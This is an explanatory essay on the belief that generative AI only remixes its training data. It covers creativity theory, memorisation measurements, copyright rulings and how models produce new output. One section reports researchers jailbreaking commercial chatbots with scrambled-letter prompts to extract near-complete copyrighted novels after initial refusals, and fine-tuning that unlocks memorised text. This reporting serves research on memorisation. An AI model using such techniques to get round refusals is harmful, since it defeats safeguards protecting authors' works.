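# The belief that AI only remixes its training data, and its effect on how people judge AI risk

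## What people mean when they say AI only remixes its training data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. Developers build it by adjusting a very large mathematical function until its outputs resemble a huge collection of existing work, called the training data. Many people conclude from this that an AI model can only copy or recombine its training data, and so cannot create anything new (hereafter "the remix claim").

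The claim comes in many wordings. BrainFacts' *How Will AI Affect the Arts?*, a 2025 article for general readers, describes models as systems that "remix stores of training data". The blogger Justin Brady, in *No, AI Won't Disrupt Creatives*, predicts that AI will never create a new genre or the next cubism. Another blogger, Andy Masley, often sees popular posts claiming that AI cannot "create new knowledge", which he thinks is obviously wrong. He asked the chatbot Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Washington's Union Station, and the answer (roughly half a billion) was a justified belief that probably nobody had held before. By May 2026, the University of Cape Town's *Generative AI*, an essay on remix and "slop", called the accusation "now familiar".

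Brady and Masley are clearly arguing about different things, since half a billion avocado toasts are not comparable to an art movement like cubism. Knowing what happens inside the model helps clarify what the different wordings of the claim mean.

### How a language model is trained and how it writes

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a language model has millions or billions of them.

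Pretraining comes first. A program cuts a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds the network one stretch at a time. For each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, for a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training reduces the quantity

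$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. After many repetitions, only the parameters remain. The finished model has no library of the original texts to search, though some products attach a search engine as a separate component.

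In one popular account, a chatbot scans the internet for similar sentences and tallies which word came next. That is close to how a much older tool, the n-gram model, works: it keeps counts of short word sequences. Counting soon fails because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of just five tokens, and almost none of them occur in any collection of text. In their essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) report the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's point that a network with far fewer parameters than there are sequences has to compress, and that compression gives some probability to sequences that never appeared in the data.

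The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Because this training uses scores, the model need not imitate a human-written solution. "Training data" therefore describes a smaller part of what shapes a current model than it did for the models of 2020, which developers made almost entirely by pretraining.

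A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If each of twenty positions has only ten plausible tokens, this process can produce $10^{20}$ different passages. Knowing that a model writes one token at a time tells us very little about whether its text is new, just as we can't judge a novel's originality from the fact that its author typed it one letter at a time.

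### Lovelace, Turing and the parrots

The doubt that machines can produce anything new is much older than machine learning. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". She was describing a machine for which a person would have to specify every operation. She meant the remark as a caution against exaggerated hopes, and in the same passage she warned against undervaluing a thing after finding that it had been overrated. She also expected the engine to advance science indirectly, by forcing people to put mathematical truths into new forms.

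Turing (1950), the British mathematician whose work underlies modern computing, gave several replies to what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. He granted that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think machines could originate anything, but said this did not show they never could. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines often surprised him. He suggested that people who deny this assume that anyone who has a fact in mind also sees all its consequences. People don't see all of them, so working out the consequences of what everyone already knows can tell us something new.

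Turing went on to propose machines that learn. He had experimented with one in which a reward signal made the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led up to it, which is the basic idea behind reinforcement learning. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which would make Lovelace's phrase about ordering the machine to perform look strange. He still expected his critic to reply that when a machine surprised him, the credit belonged to a creative act of his own and not to the machine. Turing thought the discussion could then only return to consciousness.

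The modern slogan for this belief, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that language pairs form with meaning, that the training data contain only the form, and that readers supply the coherence they think they find in the output. They defined language models as systems trained to predict strings of text, and their survey included GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text.

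"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about harm, including the energy cost of training, the prejudices that models absorb from web text, and the ways people might use fluent text that takes little effort to produce. For example, extremists could have GPT-3 write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and fill a recruitment forum with the results. The paper also recounts a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". It introduced the term "stochastic parrot" as part of a warning about such harms, so people who now use the term to mean "nothing to worry about" are contradicting the paper.

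### Four readings of the claim

Lovelace wrote about origination, Bender and colleagues about meaning, and the bloggers about genres and knowledge. People use "remixing" for at least four different claims, and an observation that would refute one may not refute another.

**Copying.** Some people mean that models reproduce passages of their training data, as when a chatbot recites a paragraph of Wikipedia or an image generator returns a recognisable Monet. This does happen, and researchers have measured how often. But a single long passage of output that appears nowhere in the training data is enough to disprove the claim that models only copy, and anyone can check for one where a developer has published the data. A January 2025 blog post, *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?*, suggests that the belief spreads because people see Wikipedia quoted word for word and imagine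 that the rest must be copied word for word from somewhere more obscure.

The **recombination** version of the claim is that the output as a whole may be new, but every part of it is old. The same post points out that this depends on what counts as a part. A text made of one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain is a patchwork, but a text made of one word from each is ordinary English. The writer, who designs origami, adds that if recombining old elements disqualifies a work, the objection applies even more strongly to origami than to AI, and concludes that nobody can verify the claim as it stands.

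The claim that AI only remixes its training data seems untestable unless the size of the parts is specified. If the parts are sentences, any new sentence an AI writes refutes the claim. If they are words, almost nothing could refute it, but it would apply equally to every human author. The interesting version treats ideas and methods as the parts. A result would count against this version if it contained a step that specialists could not assemble from methods already in the literature. They would have to agree beforehand on what those methods are, because a determined defender could always respond to a result by dividing the methods into smaller parts.

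Budd and Scarfe describe an experiment whose results are easy to misread as evidence that language models only parrot their training data. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compared the next-token predictions of small language models with those of just under 400 simple n-gram rules. For a model with 160 million parameters, trained on children's stories, at least one rule matched the model's prediction 78% of the time. For one with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Nguyen cautioned that the rules describe the predictions without explaining why a particular rule fits at a particular point. Most words in most sentences are also predictable, whoever writes them. In a thought experiment by Budd and Scarfe, a human writer who has to take four words in five from the predictions of such rules can, with effort, still write an original story.

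Some people mean that models can produce new things, but only within the range their training data cover. Statisticians call estimating between known points interpolation, and estimating beyond them extrapolation. A curve fitted to measurements between 0 and 30 degrees may be very accurate at 17 degrees but give nonsense at 80. Budd and Scarfe quote a 2025 textbook, *Neuroevolution*, as saying that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. As an example, they point out that advertisers nearly always photograph watches set to ten past ten, and that image generators had trouble drawing any other time.

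Masley scorns the posts about new knowledge, but he accepts a version of the boundary reading. He suspects that people who say "knowledge" really mean concepts, and he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them. One way to test this is to remove a concept from the data and see whether the model can still arrive at it. Another is to give the model a problem that nobody had solved at its knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data include nothing). Success would count against the boundary reading, and the open mathematical problems that AI systems settled in 2026 are the obvious candidates. But the boundary reading rules nothing out if a defender draws the "region" only after seeing the answer and makes it wide enough to include that answer.

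**Authorship.** In the last reading, people accept that AI output can be new but don't credit the AI with creating it. The creativity researcher Mark Runco, whose 2023 essays Budd and Scarfe discuss, agrees that AI has produced things both novel and effective, but he calls this "pseudo-creativity" because the system did not find the problem itself, had no motive to solve it and expressed no experience of the world. The Emirati think tank Trends Research has published a study with a similar argument about agency: only agents can create, AI has no agency, and so AI can discover things but not create them.

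No output could refute this, and its defenders would mostly agree. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagined a computer producing theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's and music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth, and observed that for many people it still wouldn't really be creative. She regarded the matter as philosophical. (She had her own opinion on it. In an article for psychologists, Boden (2000), in *Computer models of creativity*, told readers who were sure that computers can't really be creative that, for the record, she agreed with them.)

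One part of the authorship reading can be partly tested. Budd and Scarfe drop Runco's requirement of intention but keep understanding, which they explain in terms of reliability. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance could not do it again. In 1945 a radar set melted the chocolate in the engineer Percy Spencer's pocket, also by accident, but Spencer understood what it meant and would still have invented the microwave oven if the chocolate had melted on another day. By that standard, a system that repeatedly produces good new work under varied conditions has a much better claim to be the origin of that work than one that got lucky once.

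### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden did much to replace the question "is it creative?" with more specific questions that can be answered. She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had an idea that is new only in the first sense. When people deny that AI can originate ideas, they mean ideas that are new to history and are more than routine combinations of known ones.

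Boden distinguished three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an established style of thought, which she called a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules allow but nobody has yet produced, such as another sonnet or another molecule of a known class. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of benzene. If all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the requirement that the ends be open, which made a whole field of chemistry conceivable.

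People who say AI "only recombines" still grant it one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, the one she found in Shakespeare's imagery. She also held that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploratory, and that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rarer transformations had opened. A machine that could combine and explore but not transform would therefore still be doing the kind of work that fills most professional careers. Budd and Scarfe call combination "quasi-creativity" at best, since in their view it rearranges old ideas without any new idea underneath. They predict that a system confined to it will fail wherever it has nothing similar to copy, which is the same prediction as the boundary reading and can be tested in the same ways.

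Boden thought combination would be the hardest kind of creativity for machines. A computer can pair up concepts endlessly, she wrote, but picking out the pairs worth having takes the sort of general knowledge that an adult accumulates over a lifetime, which no program had in 2009. Her best example was JAPE, a program that used a network of some 30,000 linked entries to make punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models now get much of the breadth she found missing from pretraining on a large share of everything people have written. Kambhampati, who is otherwise sceptical about machine reasoning, told Scarfe that language models are good at generating ideas because this takes shallow knowledge of a very wide scope.

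Boden also answered Lovelace by pointing out that a computer does only what its program allows, but the program may contain rules for changing itself. In 2002, researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. It produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had instructed it to do so, and the result would have been hard to repeat because the circuit's behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in on the next bench. Boden doubted that researchers could get such results on purpose.

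The most common reply to the remix claim is that people also build on what they have taken in, a modern version of Turing's point about the seed. Karim Jerbi, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, asked in the BrainFacts article where else a person could get ideas, if not from experience and other people's work. One of Masley's readers argued from history that Einstein and Jackson Pollock had antecedents, and that even negative numbers were developed piecemeal over a long time.

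This reply is strong against the recombination reading, because a standard that no human meets cannot be what separates people from machines. It is weaker against the other readings. People do learn from their predecessors, but that doesn't show that a model can do everything people do with what they have learned. People also have sources that a text-trained model lacks, such as bodies and laboratories. The reply also doesn't address complaints about quality. The University of Cape Town essay contrasts Kirby Ferguson's video *Everything is a Remix*, which celebrates copying as the engine of culture, with the scholar Kate Crawford's warning about a flood of low-grade machine output. Ferguson and Crawford agree that culture is derivative, but Crawford objects to the scale of the machine output.

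### From remixing to small effects

If the remix claim were only a theory of art it would matter to few people. It matters because of what people infer from it. With the unstated steps filled in, the inference runs like this:

1. An AI model can only copy or recombine its training data.
2. Whatever can only copy or recombine cannot originate anything.
3. So an AI model cannot originate anything.
4. Displacing creative workers, repaying AI's investors and causing a catastrophe all require origination.
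5. So AI's effect on creative jobs, on investors' returns and on the level of danger will be small.

Premise 2 is true by definition if "recombine" means patching together copied passages. If it means making any new arrangement of known ideas, Boden's combinational creativity and much of the history of science count against the premise. Premise 1, by contrast, becomes easier to defend as the meaning of "recombine" broadens. If someone defends premise 1 in the broad sense and premise 2 in the narrow one, step 3 does not follow, because the two premises use "recombine" to mean different things.

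Premise 4 gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because people seldom state it. It is hard to believe on the authorship reading, because an illustrator loses the commission whether or not the program that drew the picture meant anything by it. Brady, who claims in his title that AI won't disrupt creatives, divides the creative industries into people who introduce fresh ideas and "the rest who rip off and re-purpose", and says AI is great at the second activity. By that account, AI threatens everyone in the second group. As for returns, the origami designer suspects that the uses that most excite investors require only the right answer, not creativity.

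Premise 4 would matter most for judging danger, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" offers little support to anyone who finds the remix claim reassuring, because none of the harms it lists depends on a model having an original idea. Filling an extremist recruitment forum with fake members, for example, requires only fluent imitation in bulk. These harms are on the scale of a forum or an arrest, and it takes separate evidence to tell whether a catastrophe would require more originality.

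## How much models copy from their training data

Copying is the easiest of the four readings to test, because a program can compare a model's output with its training text. Language models memorise some of that text well enough to reproduce passages nearly word for word, and researchers have recovered whole novels from them. But models memorise only a small fraction of their training text, and most of that comes out only when someone deliberately tries to extract it.

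### How researchers measure memorisation

In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). If it does, they call the passage "extractable". The passage must be in the model's parameters in some form, since the model has no other source for it.

A single attempt can mislead, because chatbots choose tokens partly at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated how likely a model was to produce each passage. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$, the probability of getting the second half right is

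$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the second half only about once in 200 tries, because $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Text the model has never seen falls far below that threshold. When they ran the same calculation on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel that came out after the models' knowledge cutoff, no passage reached even $10^{-13}$ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

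Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that producing a text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, and it can write "cat" a thousand times if asked. This is a good objection for short or predictable passages, but a model is unlikely to reproduce a page of a novel without having memorised it.

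Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a passage of the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, probably because both appear on many websites.

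Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, though not for every book. Longer prompts also extract more of the memorised text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose 70 billion parameters Meta has published. Someone using this method to pirate the book would already need to have most of it. Developers' training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised about 4% and 6%.

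### Recovering whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but essentially all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. By contrast, no model had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta.

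These percentages come from testing a book in small pieces, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, feeding its output back in. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing one at random. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their code inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1 and differences mostly in formatting. A later paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), adapts beam search to estimate how often a model would produce near-copies, which exact-match tests miss.

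Companies that sell access to chatbots train them to refuse such requests and often filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether this was enough, using four commercial models from 2025. They supplied the first sentence or so of a book with an instruction to continue it verbatim, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted many versions of the instruction with scrambled letters and word order until one worked, a simple kind of jailbreak. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

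| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorised more. The researchers chose most of their thirteen books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers couldn't get any of the four models to start reproducing *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, or a July 2025 novel included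 as a control.

A model may also store text that it won't produce when asked. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Given only summaries of other books, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books, including one unbroken run of more than 460 words. Before this training, GPT-4o had never matched more than 26 words in a row.

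The 85–90% figure counts every word that falls in a matching run of as few as five words, in any of 100 attempts per passage. When the researchers trained models on one author and tested them on others, the average coverage was 49%, and about three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of more than 50 words made up 5.6% of the coverage, or roughly 3% of the text. That share was much higher for some books. GPT-4o produced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

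The extra training seems to have uncovered text that was already in the models' parameters. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, while training on machine-written stories had almost none. So a chatbot's refusal to recite a book is weak evidence that the book isn't in its parameters.

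### What courts have found

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its output were reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training material, but not training the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, produced the lyrics, and the court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It rejected OpenAI's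 argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Getty had never argued that it did. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that Getty argued the model's parameters were an "infringing copy" because making them would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in the UK. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of that term, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright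 questions*. The appeal may therefore settle what "infringing copy" means without settling whether models store works.

The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or song. The article describes this as a direct contradiction of the London ruling.

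American courts have mostly considered whether companies may train on copyrighted works at all. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, recounts that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* likened training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and held that the training was fair use. Smit warns that such comparisons with human learning can shape a judgment without anyone noticing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the two American cases decided by the time they wrote, the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

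The German and British rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had seen the model produce lyrics, while the London court had heard no argument that the model contained the works. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that there is no general answer to whether a model contains copies, since Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The researchers conclude that class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation, because the facts must be the same for every author in the class.

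### Why a model cannot store most of its data

Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can store by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits of information. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the strings with the model's predictions than without them, and counted that saving as the amount the model had stored. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

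At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 38 words for every 50 tokens, that is about 11 trillion words, or 60 terabytes of plain text. The model could store about 1/17,000 of that text.

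That comparison understates how much of its training data the model could hold, because text is repetitive and compresses well. Morris and colleagues put the same 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, which is far too little for plain text but plausible for very strongly compressed text. Since they measured capacity in bits of information, the compressed size is the better basis for comparison, and it puts the model's capacity at about 1/2,000 of the training data.

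The largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters, so applying its estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with 8 billion assumes that the estimate still holds at 400 times the size. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because no model can hold more information than the file that contains its parameters. For this model, that file is at most 32 gigabytes, which is less than half of one per cent of even the compressed text.

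A model's limited capacity prevents it from storing all its training data, but leaves plenty of room for some famous novels. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or roughly half a megabyte, so a capacity of 3.6 gigabytes would hold several thousand books of that length even without compression. A model also needs some of that capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned.

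Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. With small datasets, the models could reproduce every passage. As the datasets grew beyond the models' capacity, the models stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Eventually they completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages from outside it, so their successes by then came from good prediction rather than memory. But real training data contain many duplicates, which is one reason larger models still memorise famous books.

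### What matching finds in ordinary output

Extraction experiments try to provoke copying, so they don't measure how much a model copies in ordinary use, such as when someone asks it for a wedding speech. Researchers measure that with n-gram novelty, the share of word sequences of a given length in the output that appear nowhere in the training data. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, since nearly every pair of words in this sentence has appeared somewhere before but most of its ten-word sequences have not.

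An early study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), compared the output of several models with human-written text kept out of the training data. Short sequences were less likely to be new, meaning absent from the training data, in the models' output than in the human text. Among models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2–3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text, and 17–22% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 31%. But most of the models' sequences of five words or more were new. Nearly all sequences longer than six words were new, and at those lengths the models' output was more novel than the human text.

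*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill and Elazar, 2024) found the reverse pattern in Pythia, a newer family of models. Their output was more novel than human writing for sequences of up to four tokens, and less novel for longer ones. Novelty also fell as the models got larger and when the choice of tokens was more restricted. The two studies used different models and training data, so it is hard to say exactly why they disagree. Merrill and Elazar's result fits better with the extraction experiments, in which larger models memorised more. It gives some support to the view that models copy, since these models reused longer phrases more often than people did, but it is far from showing that they only copy.

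OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets users trace a single answer from a model back to trillions of tokens of training text. It relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps. The tool uses this search to find the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

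Such tools need access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. Even with access, a match doesn't prove that the model copied the phrase from a particular document, since thousands of documents may contain it and the model might have written it without training on that one.

The lack of a match proves even less, because small changes to copied text can make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code in which variables and functions had been renamed. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, but each new name interrupts the matching text. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because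 the matching fragments that remained were short and shared by many other programs.

A model can also copy from a text without repeating its words. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered none of it by their measure. But the model had written a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the pale Others while Will watches, which is recognisably a reworded version of the opening of George R. R. Martin's novel. Ahmed and colleagues often saw plots, themes and character names carry over in the text their measure excluded, though they did not try to count how often. A program that looks for matching words would class the scene as new. It would also miss a research idea or a step in a proof that a model had taken from an obscure paper and reworded. Only someone who knows the earlier work can recognise that kind of copying, which is why specialists can still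 disagree about where the ideas in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from.

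## How a trained model can produce something its data did not contain

Comparing a passage's wording with the training data can show that the passage is new, but not where its ideas came from. To judge the recombination and boundary readings, we need to know how a trained model produces things that were not in its data. Two Stanford researchers have worked this out for some small image generators, well enough to predict most of a new picture from the random noise the generator starts with.

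### Images built from patches

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to the training images until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo this one small step at a time. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

Oddly, a network that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. For a noisy image $x$ at stage $t$, the ideal correction is

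$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-a_t} \sum_{y} W_t(y \mid x)\,(\sqrt{a_t}\,y - x).$$

The sum runs over all the training images $y$. The factor $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and $W_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ was made by adding noise to $y$. Each term pulls $x$ towards one training image. As $x$ gets closer to one of them, that image's weight grows and its pull gets stronger, so the process ends on a single training image. Anything original in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from the network's failure to learn its task exactly.

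Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, are limited in two ways. They correct each pixel using only a small window around it, and they apply the same calculation everywhere, so the correction mostly doesn't depend on where in the picture the window is. Researchers had long regarded both properties as mere technical limitations, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best correction that a network with these limitations could make. The formula looks almost the same, but the pulls now come from small patches of training images, and different parts of the new picture can settle on patches from different images and positions. The finished picture is what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic, in which each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

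Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel in a finished image must be black or white and must match the majority of its window. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets that condition. If an image is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, colouring each adjacent pair of columns black or white gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such patterns. The condition also allows pictures that are not vertical stripes.

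To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces. They gave the theory and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The median $r^2$, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the collection. The theory also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, the windows were less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture could turn into a leg regardless of how many legs were forming elsewhere.

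The theory works less well for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect one another. On 100 images from one such network, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. In many cases the network seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. A 2026 conference talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, reports that the theory also predicts the output of more powerful models early in their training. These results still don't cover most of what a commercial image generator does, including following a text prompt.

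The small networks do recombine parts of their training data, if a "part" is a patch a few pixels wide. But they don't just copy the data, since a whole picture can be far from anything in it. We also can't infer much about what a picture can show from the fact that it is made of such patches.

### The argument that nothing new can appear

The boundary reading also has a formal version. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that pretraining teaches a language model only to match the distribution of its training text, so the model contains nothing except the correlations in that text. They conclude that everything it writes recombines or interpolates between patterns it already has. A task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it meets any of three conditions:

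- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region that contains every data point and every straight line between two points in the region.
- The task needs causal reasoning that the correlations in the text don't encode.
- The task concerns something that became known only after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Kimuya and colleagues say that no amount of extra data, size or prompting can get a model past this horizon without a change in its architecture.

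Part of the argument is right, and for the same reason as in the diffusion case. A language model that matched a finite training text perfectly would give no probability to anything else. But no real model does this, since, as Morris and colleagues' measurements showed, a model can't hold most of its training data. A formula in Kimuya and colleagues' own paper shows that real models also give some probability to text that nobody has written. The probability of a token $v$ is

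$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/\tau}},$$

where $z_v$ is the network's score for that token and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every string of tokens. (Many programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, but that is an optional setting.)

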